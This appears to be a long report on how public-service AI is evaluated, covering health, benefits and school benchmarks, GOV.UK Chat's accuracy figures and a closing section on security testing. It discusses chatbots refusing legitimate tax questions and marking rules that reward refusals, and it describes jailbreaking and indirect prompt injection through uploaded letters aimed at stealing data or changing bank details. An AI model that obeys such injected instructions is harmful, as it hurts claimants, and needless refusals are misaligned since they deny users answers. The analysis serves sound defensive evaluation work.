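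Experts reviewed a random sample of 800 questions and judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, mostly because a supposedly wrong option was as good as the official answer. The team therefore puts the highest realistic score at about 97%. For comparison, five people without public health training answered 600 questions and got 88% right. They could use a search engine but no AI tools, and the researchers encouraged them to spend no more than two minutes on each question.

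OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o1 all beat that, scoring over 90%. The researchers then took 760 of the reviewed questions, removed the options and had the models write their own answers. A judge model, GPT-4o Mini, compared each answer with the official one and with related passages of guidance. o1 now scored highest, with 74%. GPT-4.5 dropped from 93% to 59%, and Microsoft's small Phi-4 14B from 87% to 39%. Without options, a model can't work out the answer by elimination, and it can add advice of its own.

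A score of 74% does not mean that a quarter of the answers were dangerous, since some failed because they included recommendations that UK guidance doesn't contain. The main problems, though, were omissions and contradictions. Errors by o1 often concerned the timing of an intervention. Models did better on guidance for the public than on guidance for clinicians (86% against 71% for o1). None of the 24 models had a search tool, and all are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current service would perform. The gap between the two formats matters more, since real enquiries come without answer options.

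Other testers can reuse the questions, and *Medmarks* (2026), an open collection of medical benchmarks, includes them. But every question counts equally, whether a mistake would waste an afternoon or expose a newborn to infection. A health service would have to rank the possible harms itself before setting a pass mark.

### Medical products under a regulator's supervision

For products used in treatment, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has a more direct method, the AI Airlock. This is a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which companies test new products with a regulator's help to find out how well existing rules fit them. To enter, a company must show that its device is new, could benefit patients and raises a regulatory problem ready for testing. When the MHRA announced the first five products, it stressed that selection is not approval.

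In the AI Airlock, the regulator and the company agree on a hypothesis, and the regulator advises on how to test it. The company then does all the testing and analysis itself, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. Companies pay no fee, but they fund their own studies and find their own data, as *AI Airlock pilot cohort* sets out. Every test plan is custom-made, so the Airlock isn't a testbed.

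The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) includes four case studies from the pilot and an independent evaluation of the programme. The pilot also included three workshops, one of them on hallucination, the tendency of models to make false or unsupported statements. The next phase ended in March 2026 and covered seven technologies, including software that writes up clinical notes, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

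These pilots reported gaps in the rules rather than pass rates. One finding was that devices without guardrails can start to do things beyond their original purpose. A note-taking tool that begins to suggest diagnoses, for example, would need different tests and perhaps a different legal classification. The second phase also prompted a call for guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it may alter a device and what the altered device must achieve. The MHRA passes such findings to a national commission that advises it on new rules for AI in healthcare.

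Because the companies tested their own products, the Airlock is better evidence about the rules than about the safety of any one device. A benefits office could use the change plan when its supplier replaces the model behind a chatbot, but the chatbot's acceptable error rate will differ from a medical device's.

### The American plan for health AI laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a nonprofit industry group in the United States whose members include hospitals, technology companies and advocacy groups. In late 2023, its leaders suggested a national network of "assurance labs" that would test AI products before hospitals bought them. The plan grew to about 30 labs, with report cards in a public registry, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

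Each assurance lab would hold data from its own part of the country. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* explains that a hospital with mostly urban Black patients could then see how a model performed on similar people. So even within health care, a common procedure would have needed local data.

Critics objected that the laboratories would favour large incumbents. The venture capital firm a16z and others argued that Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic had too much influence over CHAI and could use it to control which start-ups reached the market. Republicans in Congress complained about fee-charging laboratories made up of competing companies, according to Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*.

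CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that smaller firms should join if they wanted a say. Reader (2024) reported for Politico that about 1,800 organisations had already signed up, over 600 of them health systems, and that membership fees would depend on a member's size. CHAI's draft rules for certifying laboratories, described in Healthcare IT News' *CHAI*, also drew on ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and required the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

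This answers only part of the objection. Cheap membership gives a start-up a vote on the tests, but large hospitals would still hold much of the patient data used to test its product. With disclosure, the start-up would know that the laboratory had a stake in a rival, but the laboratory would still have that stake. A stronger safeguard would be to bar a laboratory from testing products that compete with its own or its funders'.

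CHAI dropped the network in early 2025, so nobody found out whether the safeguards would have worked. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare, for *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, that doctors and nurses cared more about monitoring AI after installation than about testing it before purchase. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. The Trump administration did not publicly attack CHAI as a would-be regulator until October 2025.

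In a smaller project that did go ahead, the company BeeKeeper AI runs different vendors' heart-failure algorithms in a secure environment on patient data from two medical schools, with names and other identifying details removed. Other sectors could copy that arrangement for case files or pupils' work, but they would need their own data and definition of a correct result.

### Food assistance: who writes the questions

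Preparing reference answers can take a lot of specialist work, as SNAP shows. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, built a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules in California. They started from federal data on state agencies' mistakes in calculating benefits, such as missing a source of income. GPT-4 drafted more than 3,400 questions from these error types and from templates written by quality-control auditors, who check SNAP cases. The auditors chose and edited the realistic ones, and at least two auditors confirmed every answer.

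One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer is yes for a pensioner on Social Security and no for a working-age adult without a disability. The correct answer depends on details like these for 25 of the 770 questions. The questions are hard for people too. Without help, caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits averaged 49% on a selection of them, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing.

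Scoring is simple, since each question has one correct option. The team also tried 89 questions on a chatbot that Nava, a public-benefit company, had built for caseworkers. It got 85% right with answer options and 76% without them. Accuracy also dropped in PubHealthBench, by a larger amount, so the shared layer should include the advice to test free-text answers, though not the questions themselves.

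Anyone who shares their contact details can download 500 of the benchmark's 770 questions, according to *SNAP scenarios*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues' description of the dataset. The other 270 are available only on request, to guard against contamination.

### What models get wrong about SNAP

Multiple-choice scores show little about how an answer fails. *Public Benefits Bench*, from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, scores conversations based on 459 private questions from across the country. One AI model plays the client and answers follow-up questions. Another marks the tested model's advice against criteria approved by SNAP experts. In October 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, met 76.93% of the criteria.

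That figure can mislead because each question has six or seven criteria, so a model could meet most of them every time and still leave out the one that decides whether a family gets food assistance. The judge also agreed with the experts on only 80.6% of the 124 criteria checked. It failed 15 that the experts had passed and passed seven that they had failed. If that small sample is typical, the scores are about six points too low.

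The experts found that models commonly failed on local procedures, some recent changes in the law (especially on immigrants' eligibility) and questions that combine several rules. In one published example, a client in Missouri asks how long unused benefits stay on a payment card. Missouri removes benefits 274 days after issuing them, but the model could not find out whether using the card restarts that period. Its answer included this uncertainty, advised the client to plan for the stricter rule and met three of the five criteria. The advice was cautious and useful, but only the state could have supplied the missing fact.

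Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a smaller pilot that found similar weaknesses. It used 30 questions with answers traced to federal regulations and official guidance, and the team marked models on factual accuracy, adherence to policy, completeness, safety and tone. Small models handled basic income limits well but confused similar-sounding rules, such as SNAP's general work requirements and its time limit on benefits for adults without dependants. A 62-year-old is exempt from the first but can still face the second. GPT-4.1 Mini, answering from memory, averaged around 40%.

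Changes to a test can matter as much as changes to a model. Claude Opus 4.8, giving a single reply without web search, scored 53.1% on the June version of Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* and 36.6% on the revised version. The average gain from letting models ask follow-up questions rose from about 7 points to 24.5. An agency choosing whether to pay for better search or better conversation could have decided differently in June than in October, so every published score needs a version number.

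### When the right answer changes overnight

SNAP's income limits change every year on 1 October. Suppose the monthly limit for a family of three rises from $2,800 to $2,900 on that date. (These figures are invented, and the family has no elderly or disabled member, for whom other rules apply.) Auditors write a test question about whether a family of three with a monthly income of $2,850 is within the limit, and they give the reference answer as "no, it is $50 over". That answer is correct in September but wrong in October, when the same family is $50 under the limit.

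Suppose that ten questions in a test of 100 have gone out of date in this way. A model that looks up the new limits and answers everything correctly scores 90%, while a model that uses last year's limits but gets everything else right scores 100%. An agency that trusted the ranking would choose the second model, which would tell eligible families that they don't qualify.

When an income limit changes, the answer to any question that asks for the limit changes too, but the answer to a yes-or-no question changes only if the family's income lies between the old limit and the new one. To find the affected questions, the maintainers need to store each reference answer with its source and the dates between which it applies. Better still, they can keep the limits in a table and have software calculate the answers. Each question should also give a date to show which year's rules apply.

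A national table would not be enough, because states can set some rules themselves. *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of asset limits, which apply to all applicants in Texas but not to the vast majority in California. Someone with no income and $10,000 in the bank could therefore qualify in California and be ineligible in Texas.

The people who know about a rule change before it takes effect should maintain the answers. The US Department of Agriculture, which runs SNAP nationally, should maintain those on income limits, and state agencies should maintain those on local options. Whoever runs the testbed can maintain the software and re-mark old answers, but can't be expected to notice a new rule in Missouri. A state agency that runs its own chatbot would benefit from an easy test, so quality-control auditors from outside the chatbot team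 should approve each change to the answers. Gosciak and colleagues already expect to need updates, since a 2025 federal law ended SNAP eligibility for many immigrants, including refugees.

Health guidance also changes often, which is one reason Harris and colleagues automated their question writing. Automation makes it easier to replace a whole set of questions, but experts still have to check a sample each time.

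### Schools: what an outsider can test

In education, there is often no single correct answer to look up. A chatbot that writes a perfect essay for a pupil has given accurate help but may have kept the pupil from learning anything. England's Department for Education addresses such problems in its product safety standards, which are guidance for companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges. The department first published them in January 2025 as *Generative AI* (2025) and expanded them a year later. Some requirements apply to firms further up the supply chain, such as the maker of the underlying model, but the department holds the school's direct supplier responsible for making sure those firms meet them.

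The standards have 13 headings, from filtering and security to governance. Stone King's *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards* explains that the 2026 version covers newer worries, including "cognitive offload", which means letting the AI do the thinking. More than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions during the revision, according to *Generative AI in Education* (2026).

An outsider with a pupil's account could test several of these areas by using the product. To test filtering, the tester asks for harmful material directly, then with misspellings, then after twenty harmless messages. To test for cognitive offload, the tester pastes in a homework question and sees whether the product supplies a finished answer or a hint. The tester can use similar scripts to check whether the product flatters pupils, encourages emotional dependence or ignores signs of distress. The tester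 can also check parts of security this way, including prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text take control of a model.

Vals AI has shown that this kind of testing is practical. Its *Independent AI evaluation for government* describes a study that tested nine models on 72 clinician-written scenarios, each with a simulated teenager. Of the 648 conversations, 27.5% failed at least one critical safety check, and some failures appeared only after the first reply. The company tested the models without the filters a school product might add, so 27.5% isn't a failure rate for classrooms.

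Checking other standards requires access to the supplier's records. An outsider cannot tell from using the chatbot whether a company trains models on pupils' work, how long it keeps their data or whether it tested the product before release. Outsiders can test monitoring only in part, because they can type an alarming message but only the school can confirm that a member of staff received an alert. Finding out whether pupils learn less over a year of using the product would require a study of the pupils, not just a test of the product.

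At present, suppliers can judge for themselves whether their products meet the Department for Education's AI safety standards. Oak National Academy, which provides lesson materials to schools, did so publicly in Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*. By mid-2026 the department was consulting on a certification scheme for education technology and AI products. Certifiers will need agreed examples of passing and failing behaviour. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* explains that the department has been working with the university to collect illustrations of what the standards mean in practice. For a homework helper, teachers will have to decide how much help is too much, and the answer will differ between a seven-year-old learning to add and a sixth-former revising calculus.

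The table divides the main tests between the two layers.

| Test | Layer | What specialists in the sector must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Shared | A typical task to try |
| Logging | Shared | How long to keep records, and what should trigger an alert |
| Privacy | Shared | Which details are most sensitive, such as a diagnosis or a child's name |
| Plain language | Shared | A check that the simpler text is still correct |
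| Minority languages | Shared | The languages people use, and reference answers in each |
| Public health advice | Health | Current guidance and a ranking of harms |
| Eligibility for benefits | Benefits | Dated rules for each state, checked by auditors |
| Help with schoolwork | Education | Teachers' judgement of suitable help for each age and task |

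## How is a finished public service tested before and after it opens?

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's AI assistant, needs both shared tests and specialists' answers because it handles questions on tax, benefits, driving licences and most other subjects on the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built a prototype in July 2023 and later moved it to Anthropic's Claude models. The public tried it in two pilots, first on the web (10,136 people) and then in the GOV.UK phone app (641 people, in late 2025). GDS switched it on for app users without an announcement on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had used it and it had handled over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Those users were about 1.4% of the app's 563,000 registered users (Civil Service World, *AI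 chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*).

### From question to answer

GOV.UK Chat uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. GDS is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's official transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, describes the process as it worked in October 2025.

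Suppose a parent earning £99,000 asks whether a £1,000 pay rise would affect tax-free childcare. Simple pattern-matching first rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. Names and illnesses have no fixed pattern, so they can reach the later steps. Claude then sorts the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or something that official guidance can answer. If it misclassifies a factual question as a request for advice, the user gets a refusal even though the answer is on the website.

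The software then searches the site's guidance. GDS has selected about 100,000 of the site's more than 700,000 pages, leaving out types of document likely to contain personal data, and split the selected pages into roughly 700,000 passages. An Amazon model turns each passage, and the parent's question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software retrieves the passages closest to the question and reorders them to favour current and relevant pages. The search can miss the passage that states the income limit, or find one about a different childcare scheme. If the guidance is out of date, the answer will be wrong even if the search works perfectly.

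Claude writes an answer from these passages, under instructions to ignore what it learned in training. It may still leave out a condition or combine two rules wrongly. Finally, a language model checks the draft's tone and quality and whether it strays into advice. This check can pass a well-written answer that is wrong or block a correct one. The user then sees the answer with links to its sources, which they may not open.

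The tax expert Dan Neidle put the pay-rise question to the chatbot at its launch. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the chatbot told him he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit". In fact, parents lose the support once their income goes above £100,000. He would still have qualified at exactly £100,000, so the chatbot reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. A test that scored only "yes" or "no" would have passed this answer, even though its reasoning would mislead anyone expecting a slightly larger rise.

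*Government launches AI chatbot*, by the consumer group Which?, tested the chatbot on readers' tax questions. The chatbot gave the right thresholds and registration deadline for rental income but did not mention new digital reporting rules for landlords earning over £50,000. It explained those rules in detail when asked about them directly, so the guidance was in its collection. The omission came from either the search or the writing of the answer, but an outside tester can't tell which. The chatbot refused every time it was asked about reducing inheritance tax. At first it said only that it could not give advice or could not answer, but in a later refusal it cited GOV.UK's content guidelines, so the sorting step and the final check may both have blocked the same question.

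### Three ways of checking

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a combination of automated tests, expert review and live monitoring. For the automated tests, the team keeps a set of user questions paired with "ideal answers". An AI judge measures how much of each answer is correct, how many of the necessary facts it includes, whether it addresses the question and whether it keeps to the retrieved guidance. The last measure, *groundedness*, can mislead on its own, because an answer that accurately repeats the rules of the wrong childcare scheme is still fully grounded. The team tests the sorting step separately, using questions with known labels. Each change to the system should improve at least one of six criteria, including completeness and reliability, without worsening any of the others.

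For expert review, content designers and departments' own specialists read conversation logs and mark the answers. Red teams from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and in-house AI unit tried to make the chatbot misbehave. The Government Digital Service (GDS) acknowledged in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that earlier versions had produced unsuitable output when its own staff attacked them, and it strengthened the filters in response.

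Live monitoring flags possible problems for a person to look at, which matters because some faults appear only with real users. In the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, people phrased questions in ways that the chatbot could not answer with confidence, and some got no answer. The Government Digital Service (GDS) then enabled the chatbot to ask what they meant. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2024) also reports that some people in user research thought answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK. Those people have little reason to check the links, so GDS now uses one of the chatbot's three introductory messages to ask users to double-check answers.

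The seven weeks between the quiet release and the official launch served as a final trial. GDS reported the "same level of performance" as in the app pilot but gave no accuracy figure for those weeks.

### What the figures rest on

The main results come from the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| Result | Published basis | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
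| 90% of answers accurate, up from 76% in the earliest benchmark | Specialists and automated tools. GDS scored 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand in the web pilot and reviewed 1,338 in-scope answers in the app pilot | How many answers the 90% covers, and how many of them software marked |
| 88% of in-scope questions answered | No sample size | Where GDS draws the line between in scope and out of scope |
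| 10.7 seconds per answer | An average | How long the slowest answers take |
| 508 attempts to defeat the safeguards, all blocked | Both pilots | How GDS recognised an attempt |
| 73% of app users found it useful and 64% were satisfied | A follow-up survey, apparently with 45 responses | Whether the other users agreed |

The survey percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45. With so few responses, the 73% figure has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way, even if the people who replied were typical.

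The accuracy figure is firmer. If it rests on 1,000 independent answers, its margin is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.019,

or about 1.9 percentage points, so the range runs from roughly 88% to 92%. This assumes that the answers are a random sample of those people receive. It also assumes that one answer's mark doesn't help to predict another's, which is doubtful when one person asks several questions about the same problem. Suppose that the 1,000 answers came from 250 people with four questions each, and that the marks within a conversation had a correlation of 0.3. The margin would then grow to about 2.6 points.

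Marking errors could matter more. If markers wrongly passed 3% of all answers and wrongly failed none, the true figure would be 87%, which is outside the original range. Marking more answers in the same way would not correct the error. If each figure rests on about 1,000 answers, the rise from 76% to 90% is too large to be chance, since the margin on the difference would be about 3 points. GDS attributes the rise to its data scientists and better models. It doesn't say whether it used the same questions both times, so easier questions could also have contributed.

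If 10% of answers fall short of the standard, about 10,000 in every 100,000 do, or between 8,100 and 11,900 with the simple margin. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), takes about 100,000 calls a day, according to Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access*. The government's launch announcement, DSIT's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, cites research suggesting that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. If HMRC callers took 50,000 questions a day to the chatbot instead, about 5,000 of the answers would fall short, assuming accuracy stayed at 90%.

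If the 88% answer rate and the 90% accuracy rate apply to the same kinds of question, then out of 100 people with an in-scope question, 88 get an answer and about 79 get a fully accurate one.

None of the 508 attempts to get past the safeguards succeeded. If each attempt had the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 508 would fail is (1 − *p*)^508. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 0.0059, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.6%. At that upper bound, 10,000 attempts would include about 59 successes on average.

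The bound assumes that attempts are independent and that future ones will be of the same kind and skill. Most pilot users were ordinary members of the public, whereas a determined attacker can prepare better attacks and repeat them. If the monitoring missed a successful attack, that attack would also be missing from both the successes and the 508. AISI and a separate security check found the system resilient, but both findings came with a warning that nobody could guarantee that every future attempt would fail.

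The safeguards also make users wait longer for answers. GDS considered showing each answer as Claude writes it, which users liked in tests, but the final check currently has to run on the whole answer before anyone sees it. GDS would have to redesign the check first.

### Partly correct answers and the pass mark

GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. Many of the answers it marks as inaccurate address only part of the question. The share of answers that contain a false statement is therefore probably well below 10%, though GDS has not published a breakdown.

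How partly correct answers are marked can decide whether a service passes. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 80 are complete, 15 are correct but incomplete and 5 are false. The service scores 80% if only complete answers count, 87.5% if incomplete ones get half marks, and 95% if incomplete ones get full marks. With a pass mark of 90%, it fails under the first two rules and passes under the third. If a contract requires "90% accuracy" but doesn't include a marking rule, it is unclear whether this service passes.

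Strict marking also rewards refusals. In the example of 100 in-scope questions, 88 get an answer and 79 of those answers are fully accurate. If the chatbot refused four of the nine questions it answered badly, its accuracy would rise from 90% to 94%, but nobody would get an additional correct answer. Refusing may be right if the four answers were false. But GDS deliberately gives partial answers where the guidance is incomplete, and a parent who learns which form to use but not the deadline still benefits. A pass mark therefore needs a minimum answer rate and a separate limit on false or dangerous answers. The marking should also give most weight to the facts that decide a case, such as the income limit for tax-free childcare.

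### Is it better than a phone call?

LBC reported that Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told The Times the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". GDS's account of the pilots gives no accuracy rate for call handlers, so it doesn't support the comparison.

The US tax service offers some evidence about how well people perform. For *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), inspectors from TIGTA, the tax service's official inspectorate, listened to 200 recordings sampled from nearly 3.8 million calls made between February and May 2025. They heard inaccurate information in 14 calls (7%) and found poor service of some kind, including long holds and dropped calls, in 52 (26%). The 7% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points if the calls are treated as a simple random sample. This margin is approximate because the inspectors sampled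 separately from different groups of phone lines.

The American staff gave inaccurate information in 7% of calls and GOV.UK Chat falls short in 10% of answers, but the two figures measure different things. GOV.UK Chat's markers penalise incomplete answers. The errors that the American inspectors counted included failing to ask enough questions and transferring the caller to the wrong department. Many of the callers were also asking about their own accounts, which GOV.UK Chat can't see.

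To compare the chatbot fairly with call handlers, testers would put the same questions to both, and specialists would mark the transcripts without knowing which came from the chatbot. Testers could pose as members of the public, as American inspectors did in 91 unannounced visits to tax offices. Bramwell (2026) reports in *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* that the inspectors failed to get full assistance on 30 of the visits because answers were incomplete or inaccurate, offices were closed or security guards turned them away.

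The chatbot is faster than a phone call. Callers to HMRC waited nearly 23 minutes on average in the first 11 months of 2023–24, according to the National Audit Office's *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service*. The chatbot's advantage over the website, which many people would otherwise use, is smaller. DSIT found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but only comparable to its search function.

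Users bear most of the cost of a wrong answer. Which? explains that someone who follows a mistaken answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its own incorrect advice in narrow circumstances, but users are unlikely to be able to rely on this because of the chatbot's repeated warnings.

### Where the reference answers come from

All these comparisons need reference answers, which GDS has but many public bodies lack. Jeni Tennison, who chairs a panel of outside advisers to GDS, reported in June in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that language models are hard to test, especially when public bodies lack examples of queries that staff have answered well and correctly. She argued that a disclaimer might be enough for a private company but not for a public service, where wrong answers can harm the people who follow them and damage trust in government.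 The panel advises on projects but cannot give assurance that a public body is using AI responsibly.

Test questions can come from a service that is already running. GDS keeps conversations for 12 months, so its staff could draw a random sample, remove personal details and ask a specialist in the relevant department to write each answer, with its source and date. A second specialist would check it. If the two disagree, the published guidance may be unclear, and the department can correct both the guidance and the test.

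Call-centre recordings would add questions from people who don't use the app. Staff should check the recorded answers before copying them, since the American inspectors found inaccurate information in one call in 14. Some serious cases, such as a question from someone about to lose their home, are rare, so a random sample will contain few of them. Testers need to add more and report them separately, so that the overall score still reflects ordinary use.

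### The UK's testing framework

British public bodies share a guide to testing AI, which Boban wrote with reviewers from several departments and the health service (*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, 2025). A workshop in March 2025 led to a trial version in June, according to an introduction from the government's Central Digital and Data Office (*How do we test and assure AI in Government?*, 2025). The guide has 11 principles, seven phases from planning to monitoring, and nine modules on subjects such as fairness, hostile inputs and speed. It uses "testing" only for the whole system and "evaluation" only for the model inside it.

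GDS's three strands fit this scheme. Under the framework, teams should also set target values at the start of a project, end the main round of testing with a recommendation on whether to launch, and record who approved it. They should confirm that staff can override the system or shut it down, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. GDS has published Chat's scores but not the targets it had to meet, so readers can't tell whether 90% was a target GDS set beforehand or the score Chat had reached when GDS decided to launch.

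Boban describes the framework as a living tool, not a checklist or rigid standard. Departments may adapt it, and its numbers are examples. High-risk systems need exhaustive testing, possibly with an external audit, but departments classify the risk themselves.

The framework recommends testing accessibility against an international standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. When GOV.UK Chat launched, the app had known accessibility faults. Computer Weekly found in the government's accessibility statement that Android users with an external keyboard could not select individual links in the chatbot's answers. These users therefore could not easily check an answer at its source, as GDS asks everyone to do.

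### Singapore's outside testers

GDS led the testing of its own product in Britain, whereas Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot used outside testers from the beginning. Singapore's media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit it owns, ran the pilot from February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Each application had one or two testers, and the organisation that had built or deployed it could not be one of them. Participants had to test the application and not just its model. Public-service applications included a health information chatbot, a hospital tool that summarises medical reports and a customer service chatbot for public bodies in Malaysia.

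Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. This supports Tennison's point about public bodies and suggests that private companies have the same problem. Few testers relied on standard benchmarks, except to check for offensive or dangerous content. Most used a few hundred cases written or generated for the application. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, which a large agency could manage for an important service.

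At Changi General Hospital, the summarising tool extracts facts from a patient's reports and recommends follow-up care. A colonoscopy summary that gives the wrong number of polyps may be useless even if everything else in it is correct. The testers compared the extracted facts with a specialist's list, then applied the medical guideline's decision rules to those facts to see whether the recommendation followed. This let them distinguish reading errors from reasoning errors. GOV.UK Chat's developers can similarly separate search errors from answering errors by checking whether the search found the right passage before they mark the answer.

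Testers of Changi Airport's chatbot measured false refusals, which are requests the chatbot should have handled but refused. Using the same measure on GOV.UK Chat would show how often it refuses legitimate questions about inheritance tax.

Safeer Mohiuddin, of the testing firm Guardrails AI, estimates in a contribution to the report that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. But the calculation used above for the 508 attempts gives only about a 63% chance of seeing such a failure at least once in 10,000 independent prompts. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts, more than most of the pilot's testers could have run.

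The pilot's organisers did not seek access to the test results, which probably made it easier for companies to take part but means that the report contains lessons about method and no pass rates. The pilot shows that outsiders can test a working application within weeks, but it does not show whether the 17 applications were good enough. The regulator then consulted on voluntary guidelines covering four risks, including false statements and data leaks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) reports that a permanent programme, which pairs organisations with testers in the same way, opened in July 2025.

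### What an outsider could reproduce

Anyone with the GOV.UK app can time the chatbot's answers, follow its links, try to reproduce the keyboard faults and repeat the questions from Neidle and Which? The replies may differ, because a model can word its answers differently each time and GDS keeps changing the system.

Outsiders can't reproduce the 90% accuracy figure, because GDS has not published its test questions and ideal answers. Reproducing the 88% answer rate would require GDS's list of in-scope questions, and checking the 508 blocked attempts would require the logs. The 76% figure comes from an early version no longer in use. DSIT's record identifies the exact Claude and Amazon models used in October 2025, so a laboratory could build something similar from GOV.UK's public pages, but testing that copy would not verify the scores reported for the service itself.

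In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Lloyd (2026) told Parliament that user testing and "independent evaluation" assess the chatbot's effectiveness, but did not name the evaluator. AISI and Anthropic both helped to attack the system. AISI belongs to the same department as GDS, and Anthropic supplies the model.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact has run an outside test of chatbots that others can check. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put questions to several general-purpose chatbots every day for ten weeks. They published the 22 questions they had marked by hand, with their benchmark answers. Several of the chatbots described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Someone could put the suitable questions to GOV.UK Chat now, but even all 22 would be too few to estimate its overall accuracy.

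If the true accuracy were 90%, an outsider who tested 300 independent questions would get an estimate with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. A result of 75% would be too low to explain by chance, but the outsider might have used harder questions or stricter marking. GDS could help settle such a dispute by publishing a few hundred of its own marked answers, with personal details removed.

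## How is the security of a public service's AI tested?

Neidle and Which? asked GOV.UK Chat honest questions, and its mistakes came from ordinary faults in searching or writing. Their tests concerned *safety*, meaning harm from normal use or error, whereas *security* concerns harm that somebody causes on purpose. The same harm can have either cause. If a benefits assistant sends one claimant's medical letter to another, it may have confused two people with the same surname, or someone may have tricked it into releasing the letter.

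Safety testers can sample the questions people usually ask and count the errors. That method works badly for security because attackers choose their inputs. Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes the assistant release a letter. A sample of 1,000 ordinary questions will probably miss that wording, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day.

### What an attacker can do

A benefits assistant might chat with claimants, read the letters they upload, and open and edit case records. The simplest attack is to talk the model out of its rules, which researchers call *jailbreaking*. When the assistant refuses a request, the user keeps changing the story around it until the model complies. A jailbroken chatbot that only gives information, such as GOV.UK Chat, produces unsuitable text, but an assistant that can edit records might also make changes it shouldn't.

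In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in a letter, email or web page that the model reads while working for somebody else. A language model receives the agency's rules, the caseworker's request and the text of the letter as one sequence of words, and it can't reliably distinguish a command from a sentence that looks like one. A caseworker may therefore set off an attack just by asking for a summary of a letter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, also calls this agent hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* lists stealing the user's sensitive data and running malicious software as typical aims.

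Personal data can leak through either kind of attack. It can also leak without any clever wording, for example if the assistant gives a claimant's address to anyone who knows their name and date of birth.

An attacker who controls an agent can also misuse its access, perhaps to change the bank details on a claim. The damage depends on the permissions the agency sets as well as on the model. If the software opens only the record of the person who has logged in, a hijacked agent can't reach anyone else's. The model's developer doesn't set those permissions, so a test of the model alone won't show whether they are too broad.

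### Specifying the attack

A claim that a service "resisted attack" means little unless the testers also publish what the attackers knew, what they could do and what counted as success. A specification for the imaginary benefits assistant might look like this:

| Part of the specification | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows which model the agency uses but has not seen its instructions |
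| Attacker's access | Can upload letters to one claim and read the replies |
| Number of tries | 200 letters |
| Forbidden outcome | The assistant changes the bank details on any claim without an official's approval |
| Success rate | Letters that cause such a change, divided by all letters tried |

Changing any row can change the result. An attacker who has read the assistant's instructions will probably succeed more often, and one who can upload only a single letter will probably succeed less often. The forbidden outcome in this example is easy to mark because software can check the database for a changed account number. An outcome such as "the assistant behaves inappropriately" would need a judge, and judges can disagree. The 508 blocked attempts on GOV.UK Chat were reported without most of these details, so they are hard to compare with any other result.

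### Why a low success rate may not be enough

The calculation for GOV.UK Chat started from the chance that every attempt fails, but an attacker needs only one success. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

chance of at least one success in *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

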